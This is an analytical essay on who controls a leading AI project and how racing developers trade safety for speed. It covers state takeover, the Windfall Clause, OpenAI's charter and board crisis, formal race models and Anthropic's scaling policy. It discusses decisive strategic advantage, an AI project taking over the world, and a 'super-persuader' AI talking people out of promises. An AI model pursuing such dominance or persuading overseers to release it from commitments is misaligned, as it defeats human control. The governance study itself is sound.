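Sarah Kreps suggests in the same collection that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is also dangerous, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Openness would probably help on either view, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An inspector would have to see many commercial and military secrets to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary company's next product. Brundage would allow threats of force in extreme cases, but only against projects that had broken well-defined safety and security standards, so that developers could know beforehand what might provoke an attack.

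## Who controls the leading project and what binds it

A leading project's owners, managers and staff decide what it will do if it wins, within whatever limits their government and their own promises set. Rival states can threaten the project from outside, but they don't make that decision. If one project is going to dominate the world, the ordinary details of how it is run affect how the world is governed, so a clause about who appoints its directors might matter more than most treaties.

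### How large the project would be

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how large the successful project would be and, as Grace notes, distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build a bomb and had no say in its use. The number of people whose wishes shape the design of the finished system matters most for governance. A team of twenty could carry out instructions from a parliament, and a company with 50,000 employees could answer to one founder.

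Bostrom expected a project that copied human brains into computers to be large, because it would need many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. He was less sure about AI, because scientists around the world might publish nearly everything necessary over several decades and a lone hacker might then supply the last idea. A lone hacker's success now looks much less likely, because training a leading model takes some of the world's largest computers. But a small group can still control a very large company.

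The people who run the project may not control every copy of the AI, since they may sell copies to customers who have their own aims. Even if only one developer builds the AI, it therefore may not become the sole ruler, though it would still have a great deal of power over its customers if it could switch off their copies.

### Takeover by the state

A government that saw an intelligence explosion coming would have strong security reasons to take over the project most likely to cause it. In the discussion on Grace's page, Larks noted that taking over such a project is easier than banning the research. The most successful projects tend to be well funded and to have well-known experts who go to conferences, so a government can find them, but a small, deliberately secret project may escape detection. Larks considered this unfortunate because a government that can't stop the small teams has a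 reason to try to develop the technology before they do.

Bostrom thought the authorities might also fail to notice what was happening if firms and academics had political motives for resisting the idea that their research was dangerous. He warned that a government that seems uninterested may be pretending.

Nationalisation would transfer control from shareholders to a government, which voters and courts can restrain. But much of that restraint works because rulers need other people's cooperation. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without the support of the public or the wider elite. A president who controlled the project might no longer need the soldiers and officials who could have refused an order.

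Any state takeover also has to happen before the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. After that, the state needs the project's consent, because a project that the state can seize against its will doesn't have such an advantage.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

People will find it easiest to agree on how the winner should behave while nobody knows who the winner will be. Bostrom suggested starting with a principle that everyone could endorse immediately, which he called the common good principle. According to *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's guide to chapter 14, the principle is that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity and serve widely shared ethical ideals.

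Suppose ten equally matched projects compete for a prize worth 100. If they agree to split it, each gets 10 for certain. If they don't, each has a 10% chance of getting 100. The average is the same, so a project that dislikes risk will prefer to split. If satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, so that four times the wealth is only twice as good, a project will prefer the equal split as long as its chance of winning is below about 32%. A leader could therefore lose interest in the agreement well before its chance of winning reached 50%.

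Bostrom and colleagues apply similar reasoning to power. They think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They also argue from fairness. A little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from a superintelligence, so she should receive some share of the benefit. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, so it applies even to a project that is certain to win, but it will persuade only a project that cares about fairness.

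People may also become less willing to share. *Superintelligence 28* notes that people usually benefit less from each additional dollar, which makes compromise easier, but that this may be less true in future if money can buy a longer life as well as more entertainment.

The common good principle requires very little, so it is easy to adopt or ignore. Only public opinion enforces it, and almost any project could claim to be following it. One commenter in the reading group expected everyone to support the principle until someone got ahead, after which the leader would be unlikely to share with competitors or enemies. The commenter thought the only hope was to collaborate so early, and entangle everyone's work so thoroughly, that nobody could cheat.

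### One project run by many countries

A single international project would tie everyone's work together most thoroughly. Bostrom thought such collaboration would allow more attention to safety, reduce the damage from conflict, and share the benefits more equally. The countries would have to agree before any of them had a commanding lead. They would presumably enforce the agreement themselves, by placing their own people inside the project and threatening to withdraw money and equipment.

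But cheating would be fairly easy. Larks pointed out that a country that defects from a nuclear-sharing project has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, while one that defects from an AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. So Bostrom thought the project might deserve an almost infeasible level of security, including near-complete isolation from the rest of the world.

Isolation would make it harder to steal from the project, but it would also make the project harder to supervise, because the few people inside would know things that the governments paying for the work could not easily check. The site would also have to be in some country, whose army could seize it.

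Miles Brundage, in a reply in *Superintelligence 28*, argued that a highly secretive project makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental process. That seems right, because governments might be able to isolate several hundred researchers for a year but hardly for fifteen, and everyone outside would keep publishing in the meantime.

A software developer in the discussion below the guide doubted that an international collaboration would write good software. He thought the best software came from small teams who know one another well and work in one office. He suggested having one core team write everything while outside teams learned the system and looked for flaws. Those who found a flaw might be rewarded with the prestige of writing the correction. Outsiders would then know the system, but they would have control only if the core team had to accept their corrections.

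SteveG, who had discussed the Baruch Plan on Grace's page, proposed that countries start with joint rules for drones and autonomous vehicles in war, then extend the arrangement to more advanced AI if it worked. That would be sensible if takeoff were decades away, but a treaty body that took ten years to agree on drones would be too slow for most of the scenarios in *Superintelligence*.

### Letting the AI work out the values

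Under all of these arrangements, somebody still has to decide what the winner should use its power for. Yudkowsky tried to avoid making that decision himself in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and then act on the wishes that converge. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, giving him box B serves his wishes better than obeying him.

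One of Yudkowsky's aims was to remove the motive for fighting over who programs the AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrated this with a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Each would hate the other's utopia, and neither would be happy with a compromise, but both might accept the extrapolated wishes of humanity because each expects better-informed people to come round to his view. At least one of them must be wrong, so their agreement depends on not knowing what those wishes would turn out to be, much as the agreement between the ten projects depends on not knowing which project will win.

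The developers would have to build this goal in before the AI became too powerful to correct. Unlike a contract or treaty, the promise would then not depend on anyone else being strong enough to enforce it, because the AI itself would keep it.

Nobody knows how to build such a goal. Different methods of extrapolating people's wishes might give different answers, and somebody has to choose whose wishes to include, such as those of young children or people not yet born. The result would also be hard to check, since an AI that followed everyone's better-informed wishes might do things that most people currently oppose. A project able to direct an AI towards the wishes of all humanity could presumably also direct it towards the wishes of its own board.

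### Writing a constitution

Somebody would therefore need authority over the project while it made these choices. Dafoe's "constitution design" is the problem of how a developer should institutionalise control over a superintelligence and share its benefits. A national constitution must settle many of the same questions, such as who may give orders, who can remove those people from office, and which rules a majority may not change.

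Bostrom observed that conspirators who are in a position to seize power have to worry about a smaller group of insiders overthrowing them. A project's constitution would face a harder version of this problem. If five votes on a board of nine are enough to command a superintelligence, those five no longer need the other four, and whichever of the five types the instructions may not need anyone else. A constitution can require several people to approve every important order, but that requirement has to be built into the system, because engineers who can bypass it could also ignore a paper constitution.

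Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn considered what a good arrangement would have to achieve, whoever designed it. They assumed for the sake of analysis that superintelligence was coming. Without trying to defend one political ideology, they asked how this prospect should change people's existing priorities. For example, someone who currently gives economic equality a weight of *X* might have reason to give it a weight of *f*(*X*) instead. They looked for changes that would point in much the same direction for people with very different starting views, and arrived at twelve desiderata.

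| Area | What a good arrangement would include |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Timely progress; safe AI; a way to stabilise the world in an emergency; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone; a little generosity towards many different values; continuity |
| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; the ability to adapt rules and norms |

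The term for this generosity is "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. An income of $40,000 a year for each of 7.6 billion people would cost $304 trillion. For this to be only 5% of world output, output would have to be about $6 quadrillion, which is 75 times its 2017 level, or a little over six doublings. In a world that rich, whether the winner gave away 1% or 10% would matter much less than whether it gave away anything at all. So people who can't choose the winner might at least try to ensure that it isn't completely selfish, though they would still depend on a gift they had no power to demand.

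Some of the desiderata conflict. Bostrom and colleagues write that keeping the option of stabilising the world in an emergency might mean preferring a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage to use if necessary. But continuity is supposed to prevent unnecessary concentration of wealth and power, and they list a first mover with a decisive strategic advantage as one way this concentration could happen. They also want people to be able to make constitutional changes quickly, because events may move fast, but this would make the constitution easier for the winner to change too.

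The paper also discusses a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Consent would then mean much less than it does today, and the paper suggests that it might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. This is a problem for every promise a winner might make, because the winner could use such an AI to persuade the other side to release it from the promise.

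The paper leaves concrete proposals to later work. Its list is for judging other people's plans, so nobody has to sign it and nobody enforces it.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is much more concrete. *Windfall Clause*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, traces the idea to page 254 of *Superintelligence*, which also contains the common good principle. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a proposed contract in which a company would promise now to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, meaning at least about 1% of world output.

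Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. Suppose a company makes $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). Its profits are nearly 1.9% of world output, so it would owe the following:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
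| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under a tenth of its profits. Earning more would never leave it worse off, because the higher rate applies only to the additional profit. At today's world output of about $100 trillion, payments would start at a profit of $100 billion and become large above $1 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. Only Saudi Aramco had reached the 1% bracket, and Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output.

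A company might sign to please its employees and the public, or to make a government less likely to seize its assets. One example of a company with similar worries is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a Belgian company that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. Fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor declined it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

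The legal case for the clause also depends on signing early. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interests but may give reasonable amounts to charity. The courts treat the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a helpful guide to what is reasonable. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, the parties disagreed about whether a gift to a museum came to 7% of the company's net income or 15% to 17%, and the court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right.

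At very high profits, the windfall payment would be well above 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company makes it. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, from which he later made more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay from a company worth $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew in 2005 what the shares would be worth.

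"The Windfall Clause" estimates a present cost of $649 million for a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, while the usual method of discounting at 10% divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.1 billion. Both figures are larger than the $447 million in cash that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year, but a very large company might still spend that much on its reputation.

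This argument weakens as success becomes more likely. If the chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 50%, the expected cost rises fiftyfold, even if the payments are no nearer. Directors would then find it much harder to show that signing benefited shareholders. By the time anyone could identify the companies most likely to owe the money, those companies might therefore be unable to justify signing. The small payments in the 1% slice are partly meant to help with this, since a company that has been paying for years can't easily claim that it never meant to be bound.

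A signatory might also try to avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, but the contract could cover the whole group of companies. It could sell the AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the price would count as profit. More seriously, investors may prefer companies that haven't signed, which would make a signatory less likely to win. *The Windfall Clause* suggests paying the recipients in shares, so that the company could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. It concedes that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

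O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful agents in the world and might bribe or threaten judges, lawmakers or the police. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and perhaps giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. These measures could work against a company that earned 2% of world output, because the largest governments would still be much stronger. They would be useless against a company with a decisive strategic advantage, which could lose the case and refuse to pay. The Windfall Clause is therefore best suited to a winner that is extremely rich but can still be forced to obey the law.

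The clause also distributes money but not control. Any shares given to recipients would carry no votes, and the paper acknowledges that it largely avoids the question of who should control advanced AI.

### OpenAI and its promises

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they feared that Google's DeepMind would develop human-level AI first and that one company would then control it. In 2017 they discussed adding a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main early donor, wanted majority ownership and to be chief executive.

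In an email that later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.) They argued that because OpenAI was meant to avoid an AI dictatorship, it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Sam Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, which he now holds. Musk left the board in February 2018.

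OpenAI published its Charter two months later. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was unusual for a developer, and it would have reduced the pressure to hurry when hurrying was most dangerous.

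But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close enough. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise. The promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead. When the top two companies are about seven weeks apart, each can reasonably say that the other should assist it.

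In practice the promise has had no visible effect. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google, which are about as close to AGI as it is. OpenAI has also dropped another early limit, the "capped-profit" structure it adopted in 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that under this structure first-round investors could earn no more than a hundred times their investment. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the new company and the right to appoint its directors.

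That right may be weaker than it appears, because a board cannot run a company whose staff have left. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the board had gone.

Nearly everyone who can hold an AI developer to a promise today can do so because the developer needs something from them. In 2023, hundreds of OpenAI employees overruled the board that was formally in charge by threatening to quit, which worked because OpenAI couldn't build anything without them. After crossover, when AI does most of the work of improving itself, a project could let its researchers go. Investors and chip suppliers would similarly lose their influence once the project no longer needed their money or chips.

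Probably the deepest problem with trying to bind a winner in advance is that nobody can enforce its promises once it is independent. A promise can still hold after that if the AI itself will keep it, which is what Yudkowsky wanted, or if the people in charge sincerely mean to keep it. Otherwise, somebody has to prevent the project from becoming independent.

### Open global investment

Bostrom returned to the problem in a 2025 working paper that proposed "open global investment", in which one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would set safety and security rules, and the companies would need stronger corporate governance than they have now. Bostrom compared this proposal with a national programme like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and a consortium like Intelsat, through which many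 countries jointly owned communications satellites.

The proposal is mostly familiar, since investors and governments already know how shares work, and it doesn't require founding a new world body or waiting for the great powers to agree. A country that owned part of the leading company would also have somewhat less reason to sabotage it. Like the other agreements, it has to come early, because the shares will cost much more once everyone can see which company is winning.

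Relying on share ownership to spread the benefits would distribute them less equally than the common good principle seems to require, because people with no savings would get nothing unless their governments bought shares for them. Owning shares also doesn't necessarily bring much control, since many technology companies give their founders extra votes, and a few million small shareholders would find it hard to act together.

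Courts and the host government would have to enforce the shareholders' rights. That is good enough for an ordinary company, and probably for a very rich one, but a company with a decisive strategic advantage could stop paying dividends whenever it liked. Before the company gains that advantage, the greater danger to foreign shareholders is the host government, which could nationalise the company just as their shares were about to become valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that seizing a company committed to sharing its profits worldwide would anger other countries, and seizing one with foreign shareholders should do the same. But the government might be able to ignore their anger if the company gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

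## Racing and secrecy when the first project takes all

A well-designed constitution for the winner won't help much if it won by skipping the tests that would have kept its AI under control. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much risk developers would accept in a winner-take-all race, under very simple assumptions.

### Capability minus safety

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

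For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. A rival with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2 scores 0.4, so the less capable team wins and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

The number *μ* represents how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that abandons all precautions gains one point, which is small if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but almost entirely decides who wins if they range from 0 to 0.1.

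Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A team will presumably mind losing much more if it expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage and rule the world. A believable promise to share the benefits, such as the Windfall Clause, might reduce enmity.

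The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the real situation, since AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

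If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es*. The expected gain is therefore *εes*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. At the equilibrium, the gain and the cost are equal:

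*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

In the 2013 paper's formula, safety can't exceed 1, so the teams take full precautions whenever *μ* is at least *ne*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5 and the risk is 80%. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

### When knowing more is worse

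In the private information case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In equilibrium, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the level of enmity between them. Two fully hostile teams would each choose a safety level of half their capability, so weak teams take the largest risks, though the most capable team still wins.

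In the public information case, every team knows the others' capabilities, and only the gap between the top two teams matters. If the gap is Δ and the leader's safety is *s*, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to *s* − Δ to draw level. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a leader with no gap chooses zero.

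The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The teams are always safest when they know nothing. Public information is usually worse than private information when enmity is high and capability matters a lot. When *μ* is 4 and the teams are fully hostile, private information leads to risk only if both capabilities are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. Public information leads to risk whenever the teams' capabilities are within 1 of each other, which happens 44% of the time. The last row shows that private information can be worse when the teams are less hostile.

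Armstrong and colleagues called this the "curse of too much information". They suggested that teams might share what they know about capabilities when enmity is low and keep it secret when enmity is high. They acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for the teams to build the trust that would help reduce their enmity.

They also recommended merging teams. In the public and no-information cases, every extra team increases the danger. In the private case, extra teams can reduce it, because they make a weak winner less likely. With full enmity and *μ* equal to 10, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

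### How decisive a small lead is

In the 2013 model, the highest score wins even if it is ahead by a millionth of a point. This is a strong assumption, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for a race between two states. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

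e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the usual mathematical constant and not enmity. The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. When *m* is 0, the winner is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the 2013 model returns. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers don't yet know what will work, and high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one.

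They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety improves the chance of winning by more. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private information, but public information is riskier than private information only if the race is decisive enough. In their main illustration, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the riskier of the two when *m* rises above about 6. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

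Public information leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn that they are close. Cutting corners is worthwhile mainly because even a tiny cut in safety can settle a close race. As decisiveness falls, luck removes most of that benefit, so two states that know they are close become much more careful. A state that knows only that it is weak has less reason to change, because it still needs to take risks to have a good chance.

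The case for secrecy therefore depends on how much a small lead matters. Someone who expects the first project to take over the world will probably assume high enmity, and perhaps also high decisiveness, which would make it dangerous to publish how close the competitors are. The lead among AI models has changed hands often since early 2024, which suggests that small leads have not been very decisive so far. If that continues, governments and companies would have less reason to worry about revealing what their systems can do. After crossover a small lead might matter much more, so the safest policy could change while nobody is sure whether crossover has happened.

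Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. A fully hostile state gains nothing if its rival wins safely, so it ignores the good its own precautions would do if it lost. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, the safety level in the two-team example falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Assuming that the loser can also cause a disaster is probably closer to the situation with AI than the original assumption, since a system can be dangerous without being the best in the world.

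### Missiles, satellites and the bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases that are only loosely related to their model. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He wanted the United States to believe it was too far behind to compete, but he offered no proof. American officials believed they were behind and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They treat this as a private information race, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks.

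In October 1957 the Soviet Union showed publicly that it could launch a satellite. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme a low priority, then hurried it, and an American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, kept its weapons secret and did not set off a race.

These cases mostly show how fast governments worked. They provide little evidence of how careful governments were, which is what the model is about, and a government can spend more money on a programme without making it less safe. The cases also have other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for example, might have been unable to build a bomb even if they had known about its programme.

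The Manhattan Project is a better example of trading safety for speed. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and others were still worried at the first test. The Americans hurried partly because they were unsure of Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. More information about the rival would probably have made this race less dangerous.

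### Sharing the methods

Giving a rival the methods behind a system changes who is ahead, unlike telling the rival how capable the system is. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considered what would happen if developers promptly published their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. They would then differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the front. In the model with public information, this reduces Δ and therefore the leader's safety.

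Bostrom gave the example of safety work that takes six months and can't begin until the rest of the AI is finished. A leader with close rivals might lose its lead by doing that work. In September 2026 the leader was seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival, so a six-month pause would have left it more than four months behind if that rival had continued at its usual pace. Even the best open-weight models would have overtaken it.

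A larger field is also more likely to include a competitor who will go ahead without safeguards. If each competitor has a one-in-ten chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one of them is rises from 19% with two competitors to 65% with ten.

Some safety measures might make an AI perform worse rather than delay it. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A project with a large lead could use the slow version for a while and still be ahead. During that time it might find a way to make the safe version faster, or arrange enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching the unsafe version. Bostrom suggested forming a singleton as one way to achieve that coordination.

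A lead long enough to let a project be careful may also be long enough to let it take over the world. In Bostrom's worked example of a takeoff, a lead of just over three months is enough to take over, so a project with a six-month lead to spend on safety work would have about twice what it needed. Anyone who wants the leading project to be careful but not dominant has to hope that its lead falls within a narrow range, or find some way to restrain it.

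Bostrom thought that openness would make a singleton less likely, which he considered a possible disadvantage. His main worry was that attack might be much easier than defence. If almost anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe that devastates the environment, and protection against it remained prohibitively expensive, someone in a world with many independent powers would sooner or later release one. Like his earlier arguments for a singleton, this argument supports coordination on certain problems more than secrecy in AI companies.

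Bostrom treated the chance that a small group will gain control of the future as a separate question. Elon Musk had argued when he helped to found OpenAI that the best protection against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI. Bostrom agreed that openness generally makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits, but noted that it can also improve a very small team's chances against a larger one. Suppose an AI needs three key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 20% chance of finding each. Ten researchers working together have an 89% chance of finding each, so the group is about 89 times as likely to find all three. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only about 4.5 times as likely to find the last one. Openness therefore helps very small teams when only an idea is missing, but much less when the final step takes an enormous number of computers, as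 it does for today's leading models.

Bostrom thought the effects of openness depended on what was shared. He favoured sharing safety techniques almost without reservation, as long as this didn't reveal too much else. Openness about a project's goals and plans could build trust and reduce enmity. Outsiders could also help with safety, because developers may fool themselves about it more easily than about performance. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare, but also show governments when and where to seize a project.

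Publishing methods early may also do little harm, because the methods would have spread anyway before the last stage of the race. A project could start open and become secret later, but competitors who know this have no reason to treat its early openness as a promise to share the final result.

### Safety that pays for itself

All of this assumes that precautions slow a project down. Miles Brundage questioned that assumption in 2015, in comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*. He thought that companies might invest in safety out of self-interest if customers preferred ethical firms or if safety research solved problems with existing products. Safety and capability might also improve together if AI developed by working closely with people over long periods, since an assistant that misunderstands its instructions is both less safe and less useful.

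If each unit of safety in the 2013 model reduced performance by only half a unit, a team that cut its precautions would gain half as much, and the equilibrium level of safety would double. With no information and *μ* equal to 1, the risk would fall from 50% to zero for two fully hostile teams, and from 80% to 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues made the related suggestion of directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

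A commenter objected that there is little point in discussing cases where developers already have an incentive to be safe, because people can do the most good where incentives are bad. That is reasonable advice about where to direct effort, but people can't tell which cases have bad incentives without asking Brundage's question. Customers may never notice the precautions that matter most for superintelligence. A buyer can tell whether an assistant follows instructions now, but not whether it would still follow them if it were powerful enough to refuse.

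Brundage also pointed out that competition between firms is common and that AI companies were already competing. He doubted that the simple model matched this competition, and thought it was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring better models. In an ordinary market, a company that comes second can still make good money and release a better product next year, so it has less reason to risk everything on one release. OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns while Anthropic was very close behind, which no one would expect from the simple model.

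But each additional round also adds risk. If each of ten releases has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%. Companies that are careful through many ordinary rounds might also act differently if they came to believe the next round was the last.

The model also fixes the number of teams at the start, although the prospect of a dominant winner can attract new ones. In the model's terms, for example, OpenAI's founders added another team to the race, though they thought they were reducing the danger that one company would control AI.

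Rivals may also respond to a lead in ways the 2013 model leaves out. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A long lead might therefore make the leader more careful but a desperate rival less careful.

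### Pausing only with a lead

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks now applies much of this reasoning. The first version, from September 2023, set levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The commitment did not depend on what its competitors were doing.

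Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In the new version, it argues that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the earlier commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones.

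Under the July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company will still delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one too. Anthropic's working test for such a model is that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead". The company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

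This is close to Bostrom's argument that only a leader with time to spare can be careful without losing its lead. The condition would be hard to meet at present. A lead of seven weeks may not count as significant, and it is difficult to get clear evidence of what competitors will soon develop because they have models that outsiders can't test. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival applies when the rival is close to succeeding first, and Anthropic's promise applies when Anthropic is well ahead. If the two companies are level, neither promise is likely to have much effect.

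The two-team race suggests that a lone commitment can sometimes do more good than Anthropic's argument implies. Suppose that, in the no-information case with *μ* and *e* equal to 1, one team commits to complete safety before the other chooses. The other team can now win most of the time without taking large risks, so its best response is to raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. Even the committed team benefits, because its chance of winning safely rises from a quarter to a third.

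With five teams, though, the other four still race one another, and the risk falls only from 80% to about 75%. The committed team would almost never win. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger when it has more close competitors, provided they would not follow its example. The calculation also leaves out the safety research and political influence that a company might lose by falling behind.

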